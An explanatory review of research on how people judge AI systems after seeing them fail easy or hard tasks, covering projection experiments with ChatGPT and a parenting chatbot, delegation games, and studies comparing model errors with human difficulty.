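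After participants saw ChatGPT solve a problem, their expectations rose by 0.164 percentage points more for each extra point of difficulty in that problem. The hard problems it solved were about 80 points harder than the easy ones, so a hard success raised expectations by about 13 points more than an easy success (95% range roughly 9 to 18). When ChatGPT failed, expectations fell by 0.076 percentage points less for each extra point of difficulty. With a gap of about 68 points between hard and easy failures, an easy failure lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a hard one (95% range roughly 1 to 9). Both effects would have been zero if participants had known that difficulty made no difference to ChatGPT.

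| | Extra rise after a hard success | Extra fall after an easy failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ChatGPT | 13 points | 5 points |
| Predicting a person | 16 points | 11 points |

In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux said that people overreact both when an AI solves a hard problem and when it gets an easy one wrong. The data show both effects, but the one for successes is more than twice as large. A user who sees a chatbot solve a problem she couldn't may therefore be more likely to misjudge it than one who sees it make a silly mistake. The evidence on easy errors is also less certain, and not every other test has found the effect.

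The ability model alone does not explain why successes mattered more. In the worked example, the two gaps are almost equal, at 10 points for successes and 11 for failures. Dreyfuss and Raux consider two explanations. One is that other success rates for strong and weak systems could produce a larger gap for successes. The other is that people also generalize directly between problems that seem alike. People were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so a hard success was both a sign of ability and a success on a similar problem, and the two effects added up. An easy failure was a sign of low ability, but on a dissimilar problem, so the two effects partly cancelled out.

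Asking people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve an easy problem would help separate these explanations. Dreyfuss and Raux avoided easy problems because participants already gave ChatGPT nearly a 100% chance of solving them, which left little room for a success to raise the estimate. If similarity does matter, the 5-point figure understates the effect of easy failures in many everyday uses, because someone who catches a chatbot getting a train time wrong will often want another train time next.

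People who saw ChatGPT fail were more likely to get the comprehension question wrong, so the researchers recruited extra participants to replace those who did. The people left in the failure groups may therefore have been more attentive than those in the success groups, which makes the comparison between the groups slightly less reliable.

People also use their own choices to predict an AI's when there is no right answer. In an experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to the participants' own average choices than to GPT-4o's.

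### Why projection leads to all or nothing

A user can easily form a false impression of an AI system from one answer. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that even a long record of answers may not correct it if the user keeps assuming that a single ability explains how the system does on every question.

In the delegation game, people solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of each. The best policy is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. A user who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI would give it both. After seeing it solve 66% of the hard problems, where people solve 23%, she would conclude that it is more capable than people and therefore better at the easy problems too. Under the simplest item response model, she would expect it to solve 96% of the easy ones.

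The AI then solves only 66% of the easy problems, and she lowers her opinion of it. But she still has to describe its ability with one number, and the number that best fits both results predicts that it would solve about 90% of the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones. Both predicted scores are better than people's, so she keeps giving everything to the AI. She has plenty of evidence that it does worse than people on easy problems, but she treats that evidence as noise around a single level of ability.

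Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this result. A choice is stable (economists call it a Berk-Nash equilibrium) if it is best given the user's belief, and that belief fits the resulting evidence as well as her model allows. Under full projection, giving the AI only one of the two kinds of task is never stable, even when it is the best policy. Using the AI for nothing is always stable, because a user who never tries it sees no results that could change her mind. Using it for everything is stable if its two success rates are high enough in total. In the simple version above, with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, they must add up to more than the human total of 101%.

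In the theory, this rule also delays people's adoption of an improving technology and then leads them to use it too much. An AI system that solved 40% of both kinds of problem would be much better than people at the hard ones. But its total of 80% falls short of 101%, so a user who projects would try it, judge it inferior and give it up. Once an improved version passed 101%, she would use it for everything, including the easy problems that people still solved better.

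### The delegation game

Dreyfuss and Raux could not directly control whether people projected human traits onto the AI, so they varied how human it seemed in the game, assuming that a more human portrayal would lead to more projection. In a talk for the podcast Colloquy, Raux noted that people tend to trust human-like machines more, and asked whether portraying AI as human also leads people to project human traits onto it.

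In August 2024, half of the participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if typed. The other half worked with a "black box" that performed identically. The instructions described Morgan in the active voice, and the black box in the passive voice without any human reference. Each participant then gave 60 problems, 30 easy ones labelled blue and 30 hard ones labelled green, to either the AI or a random person. After each problem, they saw whether the answer was right and earned 3 cents if it was. At the end, they chose who would solve a final set of ten problems of each colour, from which they could earn up to $2.

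With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI both sets of problems, compared with 15% with the black box. The best choice was to give it only the hard problems, which 55% did with Morgan and 73% did with the black box. The study had only 117 participants, so about 20 people gave the AI both sets with Morgan and about 9 did with the black box. The 95% range for this 19-point gap is about 4 to 35 points.

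This was the second of two samples. The first, of 309 people, had shown the same fall in over-adoption, which was the result the researchers had registered in advance, but no rise in the share who chose best. Many of those participants seemed to have misjudged which problems people found harder, so Dreyfuss and Raux ran the game again and told participants that the blue problems were at grade-school level and the green ones at high-school level. Both samples support the finding that a less human presentation reduces over-adoption, but only the second, smaller sample supports the finding that it improves decisions, and that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

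Over-adoption lowered expected scores only slightly in this game, and much less than refusing to use the AI did. Of the final 20 problems, a participant who chose best could expect to get 14.4 right, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people. The black box barely changed the combined share of people who refused the AI or used it only for the easy problems. Dreyfuss and Raux had picked the success rates to make over-adoption likely, partly by selecting problems on which ChatGPT did worse than its usual 82%, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often people over-adopt AI in general.

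The presentation affected participants' initial expectations as well as projection. Before the first decision, they expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and 79% of the hard ones, compared with 75% and 63% for the black box. Lower expectations for the black box could by themselves reduce full adoption, but the gap in over-adoption stayed at about 20 points when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for expectations statistically.

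Participants' final beliefs fit the theory less well. After 60 decisions, those who had worked with Morgan put its success rate at 71% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones. Someone who fully projected would have put the first figure far above the second, as in the example with 90% and 42%. On average, participants had largely learned that human difficulty made no difference to Morgan. But they put the human success rate on easy problems at 72% when it was really 78%, so they saw almost no difference between people and Morgan on those problems. Those who had worked with the black box put the AI at 61% and people at 69%, which is the right order. Some of the over-adoption may therefore have come from a near-tie in people's estimates instead of a belief in general ability, although averages can hide a minority who projected fully.

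Comparing participants gives better evidence for projection. At the end of the game, participants in the first sample who were ten points more confident that Morgan would solve easy problems were, on average, 2.6 points more confident that it would solve hard ones. For the black box, the difference was 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Presenting an AI as human-like thus seems to encourage people to treat success as the result of one general ability.

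Human-like design may not have the same effect everywhere. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that it led people to attribute more human characteristics to AI, but that its effects on trust and engagement differed between countries. Dreyfuss and Raux recruited their players on a single platform and compared only two presentations. These differed in name, logo, animation and wording, so it is unclear which difference mattered, or whether the phrase "black box" made people wary.

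### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

In their third experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux studied misunderstanding instead of difficulty. A person who mishears a question usually gives an answer at least close to the point, so a wildly irrelevant answer suggests something is seriously wrong. If people project this expectation onto AI, a strange misunderstanding should damage trust more than an understandable one, even when both answers are useless.

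The researchers used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a pregnancy and parenting website created by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey had a stock of prepared questions and answers, which the site's staff had checked. It used a numerical measure of text similarity to find the prepared question closest to each new one, then displayed that question's answer. Its answers were therefore usually sound, but sometimes they addressed a different question from the one the user had asked.

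Dreyfuss and Raux picked five pairs of questions from real conversations in early 2024. In each pair, two parents had asked the same thing in different words and both had received a useless answer. When two parents asked for the best car seat, one got advice on where in the car to install one and the other got advice on brands of baby food. When two asked about eating chicken salad during pregnancy, one got an answer about washing salad greens and the other got an answer about chicken liver. Separate groups of parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way.

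In the summer of 2024, 905 current or prospective parents, most of them women, each read five conversations. The first three contained useful answers and were the same for everyone. The last two contained useless answers, but 451 participants saw the more reasonable ones and 454 saw the less reasonable ones. After each conversation, participants estimated how often the chatbot would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7.

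After one unreasonable answer, participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were about 14 percentage points lower than after one reasonable answer, and their trust was about three quarters of a point lower. Over both useless answers, estimated accuracy fell 80% more in the unreasonable group. At the end, everyone could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to more than 500 parenting articles. In the reasonable group, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% in the unreasonable group. With about 450 people in each group, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

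Dreyfuss and Raux also matched internet addresses to see who used Dewey in the following three weeks, a method that would miss anyone who used it from a different connection. They identified 3.3% of the reasonable group and 1.3% of the unreasonable group as users, or about 15 people and 6. The difference is just statistically significant, and with one fewer user in the reasonable group it would not have been. Leaving out the 27 participants who already knew the website changed the figures to 3.4% and 0.9%, which is stronger evidence but still based on only about 19 users. The registered plan, *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings* (Raux, 2024), listed the choice of link, the estimates and the trust ratings as the main outcomes, and later use as a secondary outcome that the researchers might study if the website supplied the data.

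In all five pairs, the more reasonable answer had a higher average usefulness rating, by 0.3 across the pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The median ratings were the same within each pair, and none of the differences in average rating was statistically significant. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for usefulness in their analysis, which should account for much of this difference, but an adjustment based on about 26 ratings per answer cannot account for all of it.

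Some participants may also have missed the more reasonable errors. The reply about salad begins with "Absolutely", and a hurried reader could take it as permission to eat chicken salad. The parents who rated usefulness were warned that some answers might look useful at a glance. The participants in the main experiment were told to read carefully, but nothing marked the last two answers as wrong. Trust may therefore have dropped less partly because some participants didn't notice the errors, and only partly because others forgave them as understandable. The experiment did not separate these two explanations.

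Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In the MIT interview, Raux proposed giving extra weight in this training to the kinds of mistake that damage trust most. Users would benefit if this reduced strange errors by making the chatbot more accurate. If it only made errors look more reasonable, users would trust the chatbot more without getting better answers, and would find its mistakes harder to spot.

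Participants were not necessarily wrong to react as they did. Everyone was judging the same chatbot, so the kind of error they saw could not reveal anything about its true accuracy, and parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. But participants did not know how Dewey worked, and chatbots that answer a question about car seats with advice on baby food may well be worse on average than other chatbots.

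All the AI systems in these experiments are now old. The mathematics results came from an August 2023 version of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 already made few mistakes on the same problems. Dewey chose among prepared answers, while most current chatbots write their own, so its misunderstandings are a poor guide to theirs. The participants may also have had less experience with AI than people do now. Only 24% of those who predicted ChatGPT's mathematics results in late 2023 said they had ever interacted with AI, as did just under 40% of the parents in 2024. If people judge what is hard for AI by what is hard for humans mainly because they know little about AI, as the formula for λ implies, then people who use AI every day should do this less.

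## Other tests of the easy-error effect, including one that did not find it

Evidence that errors on easy tasks do extra damage to trust predates chatbots. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either the easy trials or the difficult ones. In the second, its errors were either misses or false alarms, and they occurred either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy trials.

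In both experiments, people whose aid made easy errors trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, than people whose aid made only difficult errors. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. In the first experiment, an aid that missed only easy targets found all the difficult ones, yet people disagreed with it more on difficult trials than others did with an aid that missed difficult targets. They were therefore rejecting its help where it was most useful.

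The distrust also made people worse at the task overall, because those who had seen easy errors needed less evidence before they reported a target. Researchers call this a lower decision criterion. People with a lower criterion find more targets but also raise more false alarms.

### Noticing an error

An easy error could damage trust because people draw a stronger conclusion from it or because they are more likely to notice it. An experiment by Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, shows how much noticing can matter. They first asked 54 people whether sentences by online shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. Everyone got the "easy" sentences right, including one that mentioned pockets and a hood. About 70% to 80% got the "difficult" ones right, and people split roughly evenly on the "impossible" ones, such as a sentence about buying something new and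 cheap.

Another 225 people then each read 30 labeled sentences, said whether each label was correct, and finally estimated how many of the 30 labels were correct. Three groups of 45 saw the same sentences with eight wrong labels, an accuracy of 73%. The wrong labels were all on easy sentences for one group, difficult sentences for another and impossible sentences for the third. Participants never saw the difficulty ratings, received no feedback and did not know who or what had produced the labels.

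| Where the wrong labels were | True accuracy | Labels that participants accepted | Accuracy they estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
| Nowhere (same 30 sentences) | 100% | 89% | 82% |

Differences in how many errors people noticed are enough to explain the estimates of 66%, 73% and 78%, without a larger penalty for easier errors. The share of labels accepted differed by 22 percentage points between the easy and impossible groups, but estimated accuracy differed by only 12. If easy errors had counted for more once noticed, people who saw them should have estimated an accuracy below the 64% of labels they had accepted, but they estimated 66%. These figures give little support to Papenmeier and colleagues' suggestion that obvious mistakes may weigh more because they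 come to mind more easily.

Several participants said they accepted a label whenever they were in doubt. On the ten impossible sentences, people accepted 67% of the labels, although only two of the ten were correct. People seem to have kept some doubt about the labels they accepted, because even the group with no wrong labels estimated an accuracy of 82% after accepting 89% of the labels.

### When people learn which answers were wrong

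Ground-truth feedback, which tells people afterwards whether an answer was correct, largely removes this problem. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, gave such feedback to 596 people using a computerised decision aid. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether a speed dater wanted to see a date again, predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21. They answered each of 50 cases alone, saw the aid's advice and then gave a final answer. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the aid had been right. In the other 25, they got no feedback but won or lost 10 cents per answer.

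The researchers had already measured how hard each case was for 305 other people. They then built aids that were equally accurate but differed in whether they made their errors on cases most people got right, cases most people got wrong, or a random selection.

Participants rated an aid that made errors on cases people find easy as about 6 percentage points less accurate than one that made errors on cases people find hard. Some participants had an aid that was right 84% of the time instead of 67% on average, which raised perceived accuracy by about 15 points. By that measure, making errors on easy cases rather than hard ones lowered perceived accuracy about as much as a 7-point drop in real accuracy would. Most of the effect came from the easy errors, which lowered perceived accuracy by 5 points compared with random errors, while hard errors made no clear difference.

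The type of error also affected whether people followed the aid. When it contradicted their first answer, they switched to its answer 26% of the time if it made easy errors and 43% of the time if it made hard ones. Part of this gap reflected good judgement, because an aid that fails on easy cases often contradicts people who are right. According to the researchers' regression, people accepted 12% of wrong opposing advice from the aid with easy errors and 34% from the one with hard errors. For correct opposing advice, the figures were about 36% and 47%.

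That 11-point gap is the harmful part, although it may overstate the distrust. The aid with easy errors gave much of its correct opposing advice on cases that most people get wrong, where people may be more reluctant to change their first answer. That aid still changed more answers overall, 15% compared with 11%, because it disagreed with people more often. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found that it improved participants' accuracy slightly more.

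### Bidding for an AI that draws diagrams

None of these experiments used generative AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested the effect with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They studied how people react to jagged capabilities, where a system fails at some tasks that people find easy and succeeds at some that people find hard. They registered their hypotheses in advance, including that errors on easy tasks would reduce use of the tool more than errors on hard ones.

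The 577 participants, all US adults, first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. Before each attempt, they saw a sketch of the intended diagram and the instructions an imaginary user had written. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed. The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, either in a simple chain or with one complication such as a fork. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

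In the second part, participants could pay to use the tool themselves. They saw a new sketch and bid for the chance to write instructions for it, with a reward of 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. The computer then drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and attempted the task. The others paid nothing and skipped the task.

This procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, gives people a reason to bid what the chance is worth to them. Suppose someone thinks she has a 60% chance of success, which makes the attempt worth 30 cents on average. If she bids 40 cents, she may have to pay 35 cents for something worth 30, and if she bids 20 cents, she may miss the chance to buy it for 25. Because her bid never changes the price she pays, bidding 30 cents is best. For someone who doesn't mind risk or effort, the bid divided by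 50 cents is her estimated chance of success.

| Failures seen in ten diagrams | Success rate seen | Expected success, starting from a uniform prior | Mean bid | Chance of success that the bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 83% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 67% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

Bids fell as errors rose, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted, but not by much. The success rate that participants saw fell by 40 percentage points, while the chance of success implied by their bids fell by about 12. Participants may already have had firm opinions about AI. Their bids also depended on things like how well they thought they could write instructions, whether the effort was worth a few cents and how much they disliked risking money.

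Bids did not clearly depend on the kind of error. People who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen failures on complex ones (p = 0.16). The gap was no larger among people who had seen several errors than among those who had seen one.

Another registered test provides little support for the easy-error effect, because its result would probably have been the same if difficulty did not matter. It found that people who saw three easy errors did not bid as much as 5 cents more than people who saw five hard ones. But going from three errors to five lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents on average.

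### Why the effect may not have appeared

The simplest explanation is that the effect exists but was too small for this experiment to detect. The researchers chose a sample size to give them at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents, nearly the whole drop in bids between one error and five. Judging by the reported standard error, the 95% range for the gap between easy and hard errors runs from about 1 cent in the unexpected direction to 3 or 4 cents in the expected one. The experiment therefore can't rule out that moving the errors to easy tasks lowers bids as much as adding two more errors.

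This result also does not contradict the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, where an easy failure lowered expectations by 5 points more than a hard one. On a reward of 50 cents, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents, which is well inside that range. If bids only partly followed beliefs, as they seem to have done for the number of errors, the expected gap would be even smaller.

The diagrams also covered a narrow range of difficulty. A seven-box diagram with a fork takes longer to draw than a three-box chain, but most adults could draw either, whereas most people fail the hardest mathematics problems. With five errors, one group saw failures on the easier half of the list and the other on the harder half, so some "easy" and "hard" failures were close in difficulty. For example, a failure on a five-box chain counted as easy, and one on a five-box diagram with a complication counted as hard.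 Participants generally expected more complex diagrams to take more attempts, but perhaps the difference they saw was too small to make a failure on a simple diagram seem absurd.

The pattern of errors was also unusually easy to see. Participants watched the diagrams in order, from simplest to most complex or the reverse, so all the failures came at one end. Someone who noticed that the failures were on simple diagrams could bid little for those and more for complex ones, while someone who had seen the opposite pattern could do the reverse. The second part had two easier tasks, four medium ones and two harder ones, so the two strategies could produce almost the same average bid. The main test compared only average bids. Madhavan and her colleagues found their effect by looking at difficult trials, and the equivalent test here would compare bids for complex diagrams alone.

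The summary of the error rate may also help explain why the effect did not appear, since participants in both groups saw the same percentage and did not need to rely on how bad the failures had felt. It can't be the whole explanation, because Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also told participants the aid's score halfway through, and the effect on advice-taking remained.

Easy errors may also change people's beliefs about AI without changing how much they bid for an AI tool. Before and after the tasks, Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". The change in these answers differed by 0.09 points between the easy-error and hard-error groups, in the direction the researchers had predicted for bids. The evidence is weak because the difference is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.036), which looks for a difference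 in only one direction, but would not be in a two-sided test. The statements were also about AI in general, while the bids were for one tool.

An exploratory analysis did find a large effect among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. After five errors, those who had seen the errors on simple diagrams bid much less than those who had seen them on complex ones. The simple-diagram group also bid about 9 cents less than people who had seen the same errors but followed AI more closely. This fits the idea that people who know little about AI judge it more by what is hard for humans.

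This result may be less certain than it looks, though. Each of the six conditions had only about 96 people, and this group was only part of them, yet the reported standard errors are nearly as small as the one for the whole sample. The analysis may have treated each person's several bids as independent, which would make the standard errors too small.

### Matching expectations and having clear limits

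Anthis and colleagues explain their result by separating two properties of a tool. Alignment is how well its successes and failures match what a user expected beforehand. Clarity is how certain the user is about what it can and cannot do. A calculator has both, although it is nothing like a person, because users expect it to be far better than anyone at arithmetic and unable to hold a conversation. A tool with odd limits starts without alignment, but users can still reach clarity through experience or because its failures follow an obvious pattern.

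On this account, reliance depends on how well users expect the tool to perform and how clearly they see its limits. Failures that match users' expectations help mainly because users can learn the tool's limits from fewer examples. In the diagram experiment, failures on simple diagrams matched expectations less than failures on complex ones, but both patterns were about equally clear, so bids were similar. The researchers propose testing this with a tool whose errors are random or follow a hidden pattern, such as failing when a label contains unusual characters. They expect unclear limits to reduce reliance more than unexpected ones do.

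The earlier experiment with decision aids offers some evidence against that prediction. Participants rated the aid that made random errors as more predictable, accurate and useful than the one that erred on cases humans find easy, even though random errors have no pattern to learn. Unexpected errors therefore lowered ratings more than patternless ones did. But participants could not see how other people had done on each case, so they may never have recognised that the errors fell on easy ones. The aid's limits may have been both unexpected and unclear to them, whereas anyone watching the diagram tool could count the boxes.

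## Whether failing an easy question predicts other failures

People are right to give extra weight to a failure on an easy question if strong systems almost never fail such questions, but not in the earlier example, where strong systems get 90% of questions right and weak ones 60%, whatever the difficulty. To find out which case is closer to reality, researchers compare the questions that models get wrong with those that people find hard.

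### How closely model errors follow human difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text reformatting. They scored each question by the percentage of people who could be expected to fail it. Models generally did worse on the questions that more people would fail, so an ordinary sense of what is hard was a useful guide to the models' errors.

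However, the models did not reliably answer even easy questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and it still failed some very simple ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions up to medium difficulty.

Later models make far fewer errors, but on some tasks they still tend to get the same questions wrong as people do. For *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 test puzzles, each giving three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, *advocaat* can mean a lawyer, a drink like eggnog, or the surname of a football coach. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle. The last column below applies the strong-or-weak calculation to a user who thinks she is equally likely to have GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) or GPT-4o (November 2024).

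| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy | Chance that the system is Sol, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 57 | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| Two | 53 | 93% | 63% | 15% |
| One | 47 | 90% | 45% | 15% |
| None | 43 | 73% | 32% | 29% |

Both models did best on the puzzles that everyone solved, but failing one of those predicts other failures no more strongly than failing a puzzle of middling difficulty. Only failing a puzzle that nobody solved is a weaker predictor. These percentages are rough, because Sol failed fewer than three of the 57 easiest puzzles on average. Three attempts are also a crude measure of difficulty, which may hide some of the difference between failures on easy and hard puzzles.

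Model performance on other tasks matches what people find difficult less closely. In *PhysElite* (2026), which uses olympiad physics problems, most of the 18 models scored lowest on the medium problems. Four, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored more than 10 points higher on hard problems than on medium ones. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, used disagreement among human graders as its measure of difficulty and found no reliable link between that and how well the models graded.

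Models also share difficulties that people don't have. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with people on spelling puzzles. Over 80% of people found words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", while models missed them more than 92% of the time. Puzzle difficulty matched more closely between models than between any model and people, although the two comparisons used somewhat different measures.

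A question's difficulty for other models may therefore be a better guide to what a failure means than its difficulty for people. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) ranked medical questions by how well models did on them. Strong models rarely failed questions ranked as easy while answering hard ones correctly, but weak models did so more often. Failing a question that nearly every model gets right is thus a bad sign, but few users know which questions those are.

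### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

The best-known failure on an easy question is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Anyone who can spell the word can count them, but for a long time chatbots confidently gave the wrong number.

The usual explanation for why language models miscount letters is tokenization, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes for non-specialists. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters that occur often in ordinary text. One token in "strawberry" is "berry". The model receives a number instead of those five letters, so it can count the r's correctly only if it has learned from its training data that this token contains two. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in 7,790 words, and the model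 often failed.

Models may miscount letters partly because they have trouble with counting itself, and not only because of tokenization. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy depended more on how many times the letter appeared than on how the tokenizer had split the word.

By late 2025, leading models could correctly say how many r's are in "strawberry", according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). But ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 or Gemini still gave wrong answers after small changes, such as misspelling the word with an extra r or asking about a made-up word. These examples came from a few deliberate attempts to cause errors, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, and there appears to be no comparable published test of models from late 2026. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained models on the "strawberry" question. If so, a right answer is weak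 evidence that a model can count letters in other words.

The old failure at counting letters was also narrow, and a user who concluded from it that the model was bad with words in general would have been wrong. GPT-4o solved 56% of the Dutch puzzles, which depend on what words mean, while the native speakers solved 54%.

### Similar questions and harder ones

An error on an easy question could predict errors on similar questions, harder questions in the same field, or unrelated tasks. The evidence is strongest for similar questions and weakest for unrelated tasks.

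Someone who sees a model fail an easy question has good reason to expect it to fail similar ones, because such failures often share a cause. For example, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash may recommend walking, because that is usually sensible for short distances, and overlook that the car has to be there. *BrainBench* (2026) grouped such questions together, and models got only 40% of them right on average.

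*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gives figures for GPT-5 that allow a rough estimate of how strongly such failures cluster. GPT-5 followed 96% of instructions about how many words to write. It followed all ten near-identical versions of an instruction 88% of the time. If its failures were independent, that figure would have been about 66% (0.96¹⁰).

If the versions were on average as hard as the original instructions, GPT-5 failed 4% of them, or 0.4 per set of ten. All the failures fell in 12% of the sets, so those sets averaged 3.3 failures each. After one failure, the chance of failing another version in the same set rises from 4% to at least 26% (2.3 of the remaining nine).

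Different models can also fail on the same questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect scores overall, with errors concentrated in questions that involved probability or changing scientific knowledge. On the hardest questions, models from different developers gave the same wrong answers, so asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems.

Users can't always tell which questions are similar for a model. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 250 questions about humorous changes to names. Their total scores differed by only four questions, but one version did about 30 percentage points better than the other when the correct option was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C. A user who saw one of these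 errors would probably think the model was bad at recognising humour. This is partly a problem with multiple-choice tests, since which option was correct mattered less when the researchers scored the text of the options instead of their letters.

An error on an easy question is a warning that a system may fail harder questions in the same field, but it is far from proof. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, paired easy questions with harder versions that required all the same steps plus more. One easy question gives the number of houses and the number of bedrooms in each, and asks for the total number of bedrooms. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows, and asks for the total number of windows. A person who can't work out the number of bedrooms will get the number of windows right only by luck.

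The published scores imply that GPT-4 Turbo was less likely to solve the harder version of a question after failing the easy one, though it often still did. Its chance of success fell from 93% to about 78% in mathematics, from 81% to 66% in programming, and from 74% to 39% in following instructions. Some of GPT-4's inconsistent answers came from misreading a question or being distracted by irrelevant details, mistakes it might not repeat on the harder version. The drops probably overstate how well an easy error predicts failures across a whole field, because each harder question was closely related to the easy one.

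Failing an easy question better predicts other failures when a model lacks knowledge of an entire topic. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on a set of French trivia questions. On topics unfamiliar to the models, their accuracy stayed close to chance at every level from beginner to expert, while people's accuracy declined gradually as the questions got harder. A wrong answer to a beginner question could mean that the model will do little better than chance on the rest of the topic.

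How long a task takes people also helps predict whether an AI system will complete it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models in 2025 that completed half of the software tasks that take people 2.5 hours completed less than a quarter of those that take four hours. Newer models can complete longer tasks, but if their success rate still falls as tasks get longer, failing a short task is evidence that a model will fail longer ones.

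However, a field can be too broad a category for predicting failures. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models to predict different facts from the same dataset and found that accuracy varied widely across tasks. It recommends testing a model on the specific task, not just the general subject.

### Unrelated tasks

A user who doubts a system's tax letter after seeing it get a train time wrong is assuming that the system's abilities rise and fall together. When researchers compare many models, abilities do follow this pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on each of 12 benchmarks in July 2026. Some configurations were the same model with different settings. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks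 put the models in exactly the same order. A single combined score, the first principal component, accounted for 79% of the variation.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its data come from the same leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 in a separate collection of 17 benchmarks. Correlations between categories such as mathematics and coding were nearly as high as those within a category.

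A common factor this strong would justify broad generalization if the user knew nothing about the system. Suppose a system's strength or weakness in one field matches that in another 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.8. If the user starts with even odds between the example's 90% and 60% success rates, one failure lowers expected accuracy from 75% to 66% in the same field and to 68% in the other. She should then lower her expectations for the tax letter almost as much as for the next train time.

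But most users know something about their system, and much of the common factor reflects differences they could have guessed. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and in Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the factor. After adjusting for date, the factor explained 60% of the variation that benchmarks have in common, down from 75%, although with so few models the true change could have been zero. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models from many years raises correlations.

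A user of a well-known recent model learns less from one error. If she is already 95% sure that the system is strong, a failure lowers its expected accuracy by only about 4 points in the same field, and by less in other fields.

Models with nearly equal overall scores can also have different strengths. Luo and colleagues describe two 70-billion-parameter models whose totals differed by seven out of 5,761 questions, though one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that all its benchmarks were positively correlated, but in its small sample, the correlation between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge was almost zero (0.04).

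Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* discusses why a common factor exists. A single underlying ability may improve performance on every task, or developers may train their models on many separate skills at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but in the second case an error in one skill would be weak evidence about the others.

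The article cites a second, smaller pattern in the scores as slight evidence for separate training. Anthropic's Claude models did relatively well on multi-step computer tasks and relatively badly on images and advanced mathematics, which fits the company's focus on coding.

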